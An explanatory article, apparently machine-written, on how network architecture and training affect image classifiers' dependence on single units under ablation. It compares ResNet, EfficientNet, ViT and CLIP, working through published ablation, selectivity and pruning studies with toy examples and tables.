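# How network architecture changes an image classifier's dependence on individual learned features

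## Classifiers, their units, and what it means to remove one

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "bedroom", "volcano" or "band aid". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The constants in these operations, called weights, are learned from example pictures. Researchers usually test classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images (50 per class).

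A trained network computes thousands of internal quantities, some of which respond to recognisable things such as beds or wheels. One way to test whether the network depends on one of these quantities is to switch it off and count how many answers become wrong. That number differs between kinds of network, and researchers disagree about why. The families discussed here are ResNet, EfficientNet, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and the image encoders of CLIP.

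### From an image to class scores

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. At the end there remains a single list of activations, r₁, r₂ and so on. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, call each entry of this list a neural feature. A last linear step computes one score for every class *i*:

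sᵢ = wᵢ₁r₁ + wᵢ₂r₂ + … + bᵢ

The weight wᵢⱼ sets how strongly neural feature *j* counts for or against class *i*, and bᵢ is a constant. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

Because this step is a sum, neural feature *j* contributes exactly wᵢⱼrⱼ to the score of class *i*, and setting rⱼ to zero subtracts that amount. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, averaged this product over the images that a model assigned to a class and ranked the neural features by that average. To learn the effect of changing an activation in an earlier layer, however, the experimenter has to run the whole network again, because every later layer recomputes its activations from the altered input.

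### The four families

ResNet and EfficientNet are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of activations that records how strongly one pattern occurs at each position. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet to make very deep networks easier to train. Each ResNet block computes y = F(x) + x, where F is two or three convolutions and a skip connection carries x past them unchanged. The block adds F(x) and x channel by channel. In the 50-layer version, ResNet-50, the number of channels in the block outputs grows in stages from 256 to 2,048. Average pooling then replaces each of the last 2,048 grids with its mean, which yields 2,048 neural features.

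Skip connections change the effect of removing a filter. A filter inside F contributes to a sum that also includes x, so silencing the filter leaves the x term intact. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, a 2016 analysis of these connections, showed that a signal can pass directly from any block to any other when the skips are unaltered.

EfficientNet came out of an automated search for a network that combines high accuracy with little computation. Tan and Le (2019) reported in *EfficientNet* that its smallest version, B0, reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet with 5.3 million weights, against 76.0% for ResNet-50 with 26 million. Its building block comes from a network for mobile phones that *MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018) described. The block typically expands its input sixfold, filters the expanded channels and reduces them again, whereas a ResNet-50 block is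 wide at both ends and narrow in the middle. The skip connection in the mobile block joins the narrow ends. The filtering is "depthwise", meaning that each channel is filtered separately, while the steps before and after it mix the channels. The narrow layers of B0 have between 16 and 320 channels, and a final layer widens to 1,280.

EfficientNet also has squeeze-and-excitation gates, which *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017) introduced. A gate layer averages each channel over the image, feeds the averages through a small two-layer network, and multiplies each channel by a resulting number between 0 and 1. Every gate therefore depends on every channel, so zeroing one channel before the gates also changes the multipliers on the others. In a plain ResNet layer, the other channels would keep their values.

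The Vision Transformer drops convolution almost entirely. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches, 196 of them for a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches, and turned each into a vector, 768 numbers long in the ViT-Base model. They added one extra vector, the class token, whose final state supplies the neural features. Each of the 12 layers then performs two steps:

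z′ = Attention(LN(z)) + z

z_next = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

Attention moves information between patches through 12 heads that work in parallel, each in its own way. The MLP, a small two-layer network, processes each patch vector separately through 3,072 hidden neurons. Both steps add their output to the vector they started from, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Layer normalisation (LN) rescales each vector by its own mean and spread, so changing one entry slightly alters all the others in the next step's input.

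Dosovitskiy and colleagues also found that vision transformers (ViTs) trailed ResNets of comparable size by a few percentage points when trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, but matched or beat convolutional networks after training on 14 to 300 million images. Differences between a downloaded ViT and a downloaded ResNet may therefore come from their training as well as their architecture.

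CLIP is a training method rather than an architecture. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together so that an image and its own text received similar vectors and mismatched pairs received dissimilar ones. Five of their image encoders were ResNets and three were ViTs. The ResNets differ from standard ones in a few details, chiefly that an attention layer replaces average pooling at the end.

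CLIP needs no training on labelled classes. In zero-shot classification, its text encoder turns a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a volcano.", into a vector, and CLIP picks the class whose vector is closest in direction to the image's vector. The text encoder therefore produces the weights wᵢⱼ in the formula above. Those weights vary with the wording. Radford and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points by putting the class names into a sentence. The measured effect of removing a unit from CLIP's image encoder can therefore also vary with the wording, even if the encoder stays the same.

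### What counts as one unit

From here on, a unit means one element of a network's internal activity. In a convolutional network it is a channel, and in a transformer it is either a hidden MLP neuron or a residual-stream dimension. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) uses nearly the same definition, treating a transformer's "hidden dimension" as the counterpart of a channel. This definition makes it possible to compare architectures even though their units differ.

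| Model | Element | Number |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Channel | 64 to 2,048 per layer |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Channel | 16 to 320 in the narrow layers, up to six times as many inside a block, 1,280 at the end |
| ViT-Base | MLP neuron | 3,072 in each of 12 layers |
| ViT-Base | Residual-stream dimension | 768, shared by all layers |
| ViT-Base | Attention head (larger than a unit) | 12 in each of 12 layers |
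| CLIP | As in the ResNet or ViT that it uses | Varies with the encoder |

Removing one channel takes away about 6% of a 16-channel layer but only about 0.05% of a 2,048-channel layer. A residual-stream dimension doesn't belong to a single layer. If an experimenter zeroes it after layer 3, layer 4 can write to it again, so the experimenter must decide whether to overwrite it once or after every layer. An attention head in ViT-Base outputs 64 numbers per patch, so removing a head takes away far more than removing one neuron.

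Networks can also be divided into finer or coarser units. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, counted 22,720 convolutional filters in a ResNet-50 and 82,944 components in a ViT-Base, where a component was one row of a weight matrix. The ViT-Base therefore had 6,912 components per layer, more than twice the number of MLP neurons. For the ResNet version of CLIP, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) uses pairs of one neuron and one head of the attention-pooling layer. One unit may therefore appear to matter less in a ViT than in a ResNet only because the ViT was divided more finely. Removing equal fractions of a layer is probably a fairer comparison than removing equal numbers of units, but it still treats units that do different jobs as equivalent.

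### Overwriting a unit

Ablation means removing a unit's influence by overwriting its activation or its weights. The network is not retrained, and the test measures how activations downstream of the unit change. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, clamped activations, using whole channels in convolutional networks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, set the unit's weights and bias to zero. The two methods can give different results. For example, ResNet applies batch normalisation, which rescales values and adds a constant, right after each convolution, so a filter with zero weights can still output a constant value unless the experimenter also zeroes the added constant.

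Zero ablation replaces a unit's output with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the unit's average output over a dataset, which removes the variation between images but keeps the typical level. The choice can change the result, at least where units do not average close to zero, as *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found in language models. Neither method produces the network that would have resulted from training without the unit. Shah and colleagues write that "Ablation is not removal", because overwriting a unit pushes the later layers into states that ordinary images may never cause.

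A narrower intervention isolates a component's direct effect on the final image vector, which in a transformer is the sum of what each layer wrote to the residual stream. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) replaces a component's term in that sum with its mean and leaves unchanged everything that later layers computed from the component. A component with a small direct effect may still have a large indirect effect through those layers, and a full ablation would capture both effects.

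Experimenters who remove many units can choose them at random or target those that a score marks as important. Morcos and colleagues removed growing numbers of units in several random orders and plotted accuracy against the share removed. The curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance level. Zhou and colleagues targeted units by repeatedly removing the one whose loss did the most further damage to the network's recognition of a chosen class. Kwon and colleagues removed equal numbers of units both ways, with random removal as the baseline. If a handful of units carry most of the information, a network can look robust under random removal but fragile under targeted removal.

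### Why a harmless removal proves little

Suppose a toy classifier has to tell ducks from hens, and two of its units, A and B, both output 1 when the image contains a flat bill and 0 when it does not. The "duck" score is 3A + 3B, and the "hen" score is always 2. Half the test images show ducks.

| Units set to zero | Scores on a duck image (duck, hen) | Scores on a hen image (duck, hen) | Overall accuracy |
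|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 2 | 0, 2 | 100% |
| A only | 3, 2 | 0, 2 | 100% |
| B only | 3, 2 | 0, 2 | 100% |
| A and B | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 50% |

Removing either unit alone changes none of the classifier's answers, but removing both makes it label every image a hen, which is no better than guessing. A researcher who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the classifier relies entirely on the two of them.

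Redundancy is the degree to which the remaining units carry the information that a removed unit carried. Training can limit it. Dropout, for example, switches off a random share of the units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network with enough capacity could become robust to dropout by copying information into several units, but that training would encourage only as many copies as the dropout rate required. Such a network would tolerate the removal of up to about that share of its units, but could fail quickly if more were removed.

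Accuracy can also miss the effect of removing a feature. In the toy case, removing A cut the duck's lead over the hen from 4 to 1 but left accuracy unchanged. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong ones. Most of the comparisons between families still use accuracy, and for those we also need to know whose accuracy is being measured.

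Overall accuracy is the share of all test images classified correctly, and class accuracy is the same share for the images of one class. Suppose a test set has 1,000 classes of 50 images each, like ImageNet's, and removing a unit turns 25 correct answers for one class into errors and affects nothing else. Accuracy for that class falls by 50 percentage points, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points (25 images out of 50,000), which few people would notice. Zhou and colleagues state the general rule that, when classes are equally large, the overall drop equals the average of the class drops, here 50 points divided by 1,000. Gains in some classes can also cancel losses in others. The two measures also diverge in real networks.

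With 50 images per class, each image accounts for two percentage points of class accuracy. Almost any disturbance to the network will change its predictions for a few borderline images, so the worst-hit class out of 1,000 will lose some accuracy even when the removed unit has no special connection with it. This may explain a four-point drop, but a 50-point drop is far too large.

### A unit inside the network, a pattern in the picture

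The tests so far concern units, whereas a visual feature is a pattern in the image, such as water or fur, whether or not any single unit encodes it. Singla and Feizi call a visual feature core for a class when it is always part of the object, and spurious when it only tends to appear alongside the object, as fingers do with band aids. The same feature can be core for some classes and spurious for others. For example, Singla and colleagues found a mountain-like feature that was core for "valley" and "volcano" and spurious for "ski" and "marmot".

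These researchers tested dependence on a visual feature by altering the image instead of the network. They added noise to the region that contained the feature and measured the fall in accuracy. This method works on any classifier, whatever its internal structure. It has a flaw similar to that of ablation, because a noisy patch is itself an unusual pattern and may lower accuracy by more than hiding the feature would.

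Depending on a unit is different from depending on the visual feature it detects, though people often confuse the two. In the duck classifier, covering the bill in the photograph sends both A and B to zero and flips the answer. The classifier does not depend on either unit alone, but it depends completely on the visual feature they both detect. Conversely, removing a unit that helps detect many patterns may hurt accuracy badly even if the classifier could do without any one of those patterns. So even if ViTs were found to tolerate the loss of units better than ResNets, that would not show which of them relies more on water to recognise a duck.

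There are three competing explanations for why the families differ on such tests. In the architectural view, some designs, especially the transformer, spread information over more units, so each unit matters less. In the training view, the data, the objective and techniques such as dropout affect a network's reliance on single units or single visual features more than its design does. In the measurement view, much of the apparent difference comes from what the experimenter counts as a unit, which units are removed, and what value replaces them.

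## Removing single units from convolutional networks

In 2018, two research groups removed single units from convolutional networks and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Morcos and colleagues found that units which respond mainly to one class matter no more than other units, and warned that studying them may mislead researchers. Zhou and colleagues replied that such units matter a lot, but only for a few classes. Most of these results are compatible because the groups measured different things.

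### Networks that memorise their training images

A network generalises if it classifies new images about as well as its training images. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network that memorises each training image's label needs much more of its capacity than one that generalises by learning a real pattern in the data. Removing a random unit should therefore harm the memorising network more.

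Morcos et al. (2018) trained networks to memorise by shuffling some or all of the training labels, so that a photograph of a dog might be labelled "truck". No general rule connects shuffled labels to images, so the network has to memorise them. They tested a small fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They then set increasing numbers of units to zero, in every hidden layer of the MNIST network but only in the last three layers of the convolutional networks, and repeated this with ten random orderings of the units.

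They measured accuracy on the training images, because a network that has learned random labels can't do well on new images. In all three cases accuracy fell faster in networks trained on shuffled labels, although a larger share of shuffled labels did not always mean a faster fall. Adding random noise to every unit of the digit and CIFAR-10 networks gave the same result.

Shuffled labels are an artificial condition, so the group also trained 200 copies of one CIFAR-10 network on correct labels. The copies differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate. The five that generalised best were more robust to losing units than the five that generalised worst. In another 192 CIFAR-10 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy (1 would mean identical rankings). If copies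 of a single design differ this much, comparing one downloaded ResNet with one downloaded ViT provides little evidence about ResNets and ViTs in general.

The more controversial finding concerned class selectivity, which Morcos and colleagues defined for each unit as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. A unit that averages 3 for bedrooms and 1 for the other classes scores 0.5.

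Removing the more selective units did not do the most damage, as it would have if the networks depended mainly on them. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage from removing it (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was negative (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers. In the ResNet-50, removing highly selective channels did no more harm than removing others.

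### Large losses in single classes

Zhou and colleagues repeated the removals but looked at each class separately. They used AlexNet, an early convolutional network without skip connections, and ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. They trained both on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Their most detailed results come from AlexNet on Places.

One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, responded to beds. Setting it to zero lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy for "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and for "bedroom" by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, removal lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points, but removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by more than 1 point.

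These figures need a control because some class always loses the most accuracy. For this control, Zhou and colleagues treated a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per unit, then randomly rotated the axes so that each new one mixed all the units. They set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. Like ablating a unit, this removes one dimension, but that dimension is a mixture of units. In conv5 of AlexNet and the last stage of ResNet-18, removing real units caused larger worst-class losses than removing random directions. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

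Specialisation may not explain the whole gap. Some units vary much more than others from image to image, while a random mixture of all units tends to vary by a moderate amount. Removing the most variable units could therefore do more damage than removing any mixture, even if those units were not specialised. Variability less easily explains the result of a separate test. The group trained a simple model on the units of three AlexNets to predict which class each unit's removal would hurt most, then applied it to two AlexNets that had started from different random weights. Using only the units' selectivity for each class, the model predicted the right class for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes.

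When Zhou and colleagues targeted one class at a time, removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. For the classes they plotted individually, accuracy was very low after 10 to 15 removals. Removing the same number of random units had almost no effect.

Targeting can exaggerate the damage if it picks units whose removal happens to hurt the particular test images. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this problem by ranking units on the training images and measuring the damage on other images. They removed units from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another convolutional network without skip connections. The layer has 512 units. They also measured class accuracy differently, by testing how well the network could tell one class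 from all the others on a balanced set of images, where guessing would score 50%. The results for "ski resort" were as follows.

| Units set to zero | "Ski resort" against the rest (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

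The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The results were similar for other classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

So about 4% of the layer's units carried most of what the network used to recognise a given scene, but those units also helped it recognise other scenes. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, which amounts to about 255 points of class accuracy summed over 365 classes. "Ski resort" can account for at most 100 of those points, so other classes must have lost the rest, as expected if many kinds of scene contain trees and houses.

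### Why both results can be true

Much of the disagreement arises from averaging accuracy across classes. Suppose that removing unit A lowers accuracy on one class by 40 points, and removing unit B lowers it on each of 100 classes by 1 point. With 365 classes, removing A lowers overall accuracy by 0.11 points and removing B lowers it by 0.27. Unit B looks more than twice as important, although it is probably not very selective, and the overall figure hides A's large effect on one class. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in AlexNet, where removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more.

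Depth also affects the results of removing units. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) removed units from small fully connected networks. Selective units seemed unimportant when they ranked units from all layers together, but within a single layer, removing selective units generally did more harm than removing random ones. They attribute this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Deeper layers contain more selective units and also more redundancy, so a pooled ranking puts many units at the top that can be removed with little harm. The within-layer relationship was weaker in networks with batch normalisation, which all standard ResNets use.

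In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) report a more direct test in ResNet-50. They trained ten copies on ImageNet and removed channels from one stage at a time, either in random order or starting with the most selective. In the last stage, removing the selective channels first lowered accuracy more. In the three earlier stages, random removal lowered it more, so selective channels there seem to matter less for overall accuracy. Pooling across the whole network therefore can't be the only reason for what Morcos and colleagues found, although each stage still contains several layers.

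Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity rises sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and then falls in all but the last stage. Penalising selectivity in the earlier stages from the start of training made the final network clearly worse, but when they began the penalty after five epochs, the network was almost as good as one trained without it. They conclude that the selective channels in those stages are left over from a brief period in which the network needed them, which would explain why it learns channels that it can later spare.

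Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, applied the same kind of penalty on selectivity throughout training. It raised test accuracy by more than 2% in a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with an accuracy loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

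This is compatible with the evidence from the bed unit. Ablation tests whether a trained network depends on a unit it has, while training with the penalty tests whether a network needs to develop such units at all. A network can depend heavily on its bed unit even if the same architecture, trained differently, would recognise bedrooms just as well without one. Dependence on single units therefore comes at least partly from training.

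### Units that cover for each other

These single-unit results may understate dependence, because a second unit may carry the same information. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this by removing units in pairs from a tiny digit classifier. It had 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and classified 94.6% of test images correctly. Removing some pairs lowered accuracy by more than the two single removals combined. In one case, more than half of the images of the digit 6 were classified correctly after either unit was removed alone but misclassified after both were removed.

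This is the duck-and-hen situation in a trained network, but a network this small is weak evidence about ResNet. Removing its most important unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, whereas removing a single channel from a large convolutional network lowers it by a fraction of a point. A ResNet-50 also has too many pairs of channels to test, with about 2.1 million in one layer of 2,048 channels.

Removing units cumulatively is more practical. In one layer of 500 units in a CIFAR-10 network, Amjad and colleagues had to remove roughly the 250 most informative units before the network could no longer classify images. Yet 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy, so the layer held the information it needed more than twice over.

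Removing a unit can also be harmless because the unit never activates. Amjad and colleagues suspected this in another layer of the same network, where only about 70 of 250 units seemed to be active. Inactivity does not appear to explain the small losses near the end of standard convolutional networks, since *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports no inactive units in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, ResNet-18 or VGG-16.

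Training can change how widely a network spreads information across its units. Morcos and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation tolerated the loss of channels much better than those without it. Zhou and colleagues added dropout at a rate of 0.5 to AlexNet's conv5 layer. Removing a conv5 unit then caused a much smaller accuracy loss in the worst-affected class, but removing a unit from the layer before it caused a larger one. Some of the dependence on single units had therefore moved to the earlier layer, which a test of conv5 alone would have missed.

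### Newer tests on ResNet

ResNet-50 has units that resemble the bed unit. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in the second-to-last layer that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Removing it lowered accuracy mostly for cats and other felines. The unit feeds directly into the final layer, so there are no layers in between that could compensate for its loss or make the effect worse.

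Ji and colleagues illustrate the effect with this one unit and mention a similar pattern in a ViT-B/16 (the ViT-Base model with 16-pixel patches), so they do not establish how common such units are in either network. Most of their paper concerns a way of checking labels such as "cat eyes", in which they generate new images from the label and count how many activate the unit more strongly than 99% of real images do. For ResNet-50, an average of 86% of the generated images did so, against 58% for the best earlier method. The comparison favors their method because they discard labels that score below the initial average and then recalculate the average. Without this step, the average was 73%.

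Meyes and colleagues tested whether retraining can repair the damage. They removed a quarter of the filters in one layer of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and retrained the network. After one epoch, its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the five highest-scoring classes) was within a percentage point of the original. Even after they had removed about 80% of the layer's filters in steps, retraining brought accuracy back to within 4 points of the original.

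In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) report damage that retraining did not repair. They use "neurons" to mean single weights, so they removed connections rather than units. They ranked a network's weights by absolute size, set one tenth of them to zero, held those at zero and trained the rest for 20 more epochs. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 recovered from the loss of any tenth except the one with the largest weights. Within that tenth, the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The paper is inconsistent about how severe the damage was: final accuracy is 10 to 20% below the baseline in the abstract, but at chance level for both ResNets on CIFAR-10 in the results section.

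Batch normalisation may be responsible, though Chen and colleagues do not consider this. It multiplies each channel by a learned scaling constant, which starts at 1 and usually stays much larger than the weights inside filters. A ResNet-50 has well over 20,000 such constants among about 26 million weights, or roughly 0.1%. If the ranking included them, holding the top 0.1% at zero would disable whole channels, and retraining could not restore them. This is a guess, because the paper's notation includes only filter weights and biases. Batch normalisation would also explain why LeNet, which does not use it in its standard form, stayed above chance in the same test.

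The largest weights were generally not the most important ones. Chen and colleagues set weights to zero one at a time and found that at most about a quarter of the largest 10% were also among the 10% with the greatest effect on accuracy, compared with 10% expected by chance. They caution that removing one weight from a ResNet changes accuracy so little that the ranking by effect on accuracy is noisy, and they give no estimates of variance.

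### EfficientNet

No published study appears to have removed single units from a trained EfficientNet and measured the loss of accuracy. Some tests of EfficientNet add noise to visual features, but they leave its units intact. The nearest evidence comes from pruning, in which engineers remove many channels to reduce the computation a network needs, and usually retrain what is left.

*Knapsack Pruning with Inner Distillation* (2020) reduced EfficientNet-B0 from 0.39 to 0.21 billion operations per image, and accuracy fell from 77.3% to 75.5%. When the next larger version, B1, was pruned to B0's operation count, its accuracy fell from 79.2% to 78.3%. The networks were retrained after pruning, so these results show that a smaller EfficientNet can be nearly as accurate, but not how accurate the original would be if channels were removed without retraining.

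A result without retraining comes from a different network, Xception, which uses depthwise convolutions like EfficientNet but lacks its gates. *Channel Pruning for Accelerating Very Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied a standard filter-pruning method to a 50-layer Xception until it ran twice as fast. Top-5 accuracy fell from 92.8% to zero, and retraining then reduced the loss to 4.3 points. The paper's own pruning method lost only 2.9 points at the same speed before any retraining, so most of the collapse was due to the choice of pruning method rather than the fragility of depthwise networks.

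What a missing channel should do in EfficientNet therefore has to be worked out from the design, and the rest of this account is reasoning and not a test result. Leaving aside normalisation, channel *m* of the narrow layer at the end of a block receives

y_m = p_m1 g_1 d_1 + p_m2 g_2 d_2 + …

where d_k is the filtered channel *k*, g_k is its gate (a number between 0 and 1), and p_mk is a mixing weight.

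In the middle convolution of a ResNet-50 block, each filter takes input from all the channels before it, so losing one channel slightly alters every output. A depthwise filter in EfficientNet-B0 takes input only from its own channel. If that channel is zero, the filter's output becomes a constant, and the other filters' outputs don't change, so they can't compensate for the loss. When a later layer mixes the channels, the lost channel is one of at least 96 terms in each sum in the blocks that widen their input sixfold. On this basis alone, removing one widened channel should usually do little harm.

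The gates complicate this because zeroing channel 1 before them also changes g_2, g_3 and the rest. For example, a simplified gate for channel 2 might equal σ(2a₁ − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the channel averages and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If both averages are 1, the gate is σ(1) = 0.73. If channel 1 is zeroed, the gate becomes σ(−1) = 0.27, and channel 2 shrinks to about 37% of its former strength even though only channel 1 was removed. With some other weights, the gate would open wider and might partly compensate for the loss. There is no particular reason to expect this, since the gates were trained with channel 1 present.

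Removing a channel from a narrow layer probably has the largest effect. B0's narrow layers have as few as 16 channels, and every widened channel in the next block is computed from all 16, so removing one affects the whole block. A skip connection between two narrow layers also carries the effect forward, although later blocks can add new values to the same channel.

An experimenter could separate these effects fairly easily in a trained EfficientNet by zeroing a widened channel either before or after the gates act and comparing the losses in accuracy. Zeroing it afterwards removes only that channel's term from the sum, while zeroing it beforehand also changes how the gates scale the other channels. The difference would measure how much the gating increases or reduces the damage.

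## The view that transformers spread information over more units

Vision transformers can lose many of their attention heads or MLP neurons and still classify most images correctly. In *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) switched off random attention heads in every layer of a ViT and, in a separate test, random MLP neurons, without retraining the network. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed high with 30 to 50% of either missing.

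In the architectural view, this tolerance comes from the transformer's residual stream, parallel heads, wide MLP layers and normalisation. Liu and colleagues did not repeat their test on a convolutional network, so it can't show whether these features are the cause. They also attribute some of the spare capacity in the MLP layers to dropout, which is a training technique rather than part of the architecture.

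### How the design could protect against lost units

In ViT-Base, the residual stream for a patch ends as the sum of a starting vector and 24 updates:

z_final = z₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂

where z₀ is the starting vector, and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention and MLP steps of layer *k* add. If an experimenter zeroes one dimension after layer 3, the 18 updates still to come can refill it. Part of this refilling needs no reaction to the damage, since later layers would have written there anyway. Later layers may also change what they write because something is missing.

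The evidence for such a reaction comes from language models, which are built from similar layers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after an attention layer was removed, one later attention layer had a much larger effect on the output, while the others hardly changed. This happened in networks trained without dropout, so dropout is not required. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how the neurons of the last MLP layer responded when single attention heads were removed. Roughly 60% barely changed and the other 40% changed by varying amounts, which means many neurons took part in the adjustment. Neither study tested image classifiers, and both removed attention rather than single neurons or stream dimensions.

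ResNet also keeps a running sum, but interrupts it more often. Each of ResNet-50's four stages has only three to six blocks, and the skip connection at the start of a stage passes the sum through a convolution because the number of channels changes. Later blocks therefore have fewer chances to restore a lost channel before the network mixes it into a new set of channels.

Attention heads could provide a second kind of backup. If two heads both attend to the patches that show a dog's ear, the network can lose one head and still pass on information about the ear. Liu and colleagues note that many heads attend to overlapping regions. In any layer, a head can also draw on any patch, whereas a 3 × 3 convolution draws only on neighbouring positions. A later head can therefore pick up information that an earlier head failed to pass on.

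A simpler argument for this view is based on layer width. One neuron is about 0.03% of an MLP layer in ViT-Base, whereas one channel is 1.6% of a 64-channel layer in ResNet-50's first stage. If both layers need to carry a similar amount of information, the narrower one has less room for copies of that information.

Layer normalisation can partly compensate for the loss of units. If a random half of the 768 entries in a patch vector are set to zero, and the entries averaged about zero beforehand, the vector's spread falls to 1/√2, or 71%, of its former value. Layer normalisation divides by the spread, so each surviving entry grows by a factor of 1.41. A neuron in the next MLP layer computes a weighted sum of these entries. Losing half of them would halve that sum on average, but with the rescaling it falls only to 71%. Batch normalisation in a trained ResNet doesn't adjust in this way because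 it divides by a fixed number stored during training.

The rescaling does not always help. Removing an entry far larger than the others makes the rest grow sharply, which may push the next layer into a state that never occurred in training. Rescaling can also hide damage by suppressing a change in the class scores even when the answer changes, so Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy instead in their transformer tests.

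*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests the residual stream more directly, though in models that answer questions about images. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons in one layer of PaliGemma, about 49% of the layer's width, lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point. Zeroing 2,000 neurons (56%) in Qwen2-VL did not lower accuracy at all. The researchers credit the residual stream, which they say "patches around missing dimensions effortlessly". But a third model, LLaVA, was more fragile, and small sets of selected neurons affected its answers. LLaVA also has a residual stream, so the stream alone can't explain the other models' robustness. The researchers suggest that LLaVA is fragile because its answer forms late and within a few layers.

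### Zeroing part of a block's input

The best-known numbers for image classifiers come from an appendix to *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021), a study mostly about hiding patches of the image. The researchers set a random 25, 50 or 75% of the input features to one block of a trained network to zero and measured accuracy on ImageNet. They tested two transformers, ViT-L and DeiT-B. ViT-L has 24 layers, a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions and over 300 million weights. DeiT-B has the design of ViT-Base and 86 million weights, and its developers trained it with heavy augmentation, distorting and mixing the training images in many ways. In the much smaller ResNet-50, the researchers applied the same test to the input to each of the four stages and to the last set of channels before average pooling.

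| Where the features were zeroed | Accuracy, 25% zeroed | 50% zeroed | 75% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, range over six blocks | 73.3–76.3% | 60.6–70.6% | 26.0–53.4% |
| DeiT-B, range over six blocks | 48.5–62.0% | 28.4–43.9% | 10.9–24.1% |
| ResNet-50, input to stage 1 (64 channels) | 0.14% | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| ResNet-50, input to stage 2 (256 channels) | 45.1% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50, input to stage 3 (512 channels) | 69.2% | 28.4% | 0.5% |
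| ResNet-50, input to stage 4 (1,024 channels) | 74.0% | 64.1% | 19.0% |
| ResNet-50, before pooling (2,048 channels) | 75.7% | 75.2% | 73.6% |

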